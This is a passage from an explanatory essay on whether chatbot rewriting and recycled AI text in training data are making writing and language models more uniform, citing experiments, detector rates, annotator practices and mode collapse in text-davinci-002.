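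In that experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The meaning stayed nearly the same, but the texts usually became more alike in complexity, with the variance typically falling by 21–50%. There were exceptions, such as a rise of about 23% when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

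About 778,000 of the 880,000 texts belong to a separate analysis of how writing changed over time. They are Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variance in complexity declined in all three groups after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling among the abstracts, but the decline became nearly three times as fast. Increases in chatbot use predicted later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts but not for the news. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because other influences on writing may have changed over the same period.

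The effect of rewriting on variety can also depend on how varied the existing texts are. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI rewrites made news coverage more varied in meaning where existing coverage was fairly uniform, but less varied where it was already diverse.

Text that a person wrote and a chatbot polished can pass into training data as human writing, because it has a human author and that author's ideas, and some detectors miss most of it. On a set of texts that people had written together with chatbots, Open Pangram flagged 94% and the second detector that Visokay and colleagues used flagged 34%, so a company that filtered its data with the second would keep about two-thirds of them. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that whatever people and institutions choose to keep becomes future training data. If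 people keep a chatbot's phrasing because it sounds professional, later models will learn it from them.

Annotators can also pass on a chatbot's style. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues as evidence that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had started using language models to produce data they were supposed to write themselves. An annotator who submits a story written by ChatGPT is supplying model text labeled as human writing. This could spread the style of one company's chatbot to another's, even if neither company intended it. Workers might also ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, and so pass on its preferences. But a study of Mechanical Turk doesn't show how common either practice is among the annotators that large AI companies hire.

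### Sameness before the web filled up

Chatbot text on the web can't explain how the sameness began. Janus described mode collapse in text-davinci-002 three weeks before ChatGPT's release, when almost no text on the web was AI-generated, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly on answers from its own earlier models, so deliberate recycling may have contributed. But recycling could only pass on habits that the earlier models had acquired in some other way.

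Recycling better explains why companies' models might have become more alike since 2022, because it can carry one company's habits into another's models. If it is the main cause, similarity between models should have increased as chatbot text spread. The evidence is mixed, since Qiu and colleagues' two measures of similarity in meaning moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2026.

A more direct test would be to train two base models of the same size, one on web pages from before ChatGPT and the other on pages from 2026, and then give both the same post-training. If the second model were much closer to existing chatbots in its most common answers and phrases, recycled web text would be the likely cause. If both were equally close, the cause would have to be older human writing or post-training.
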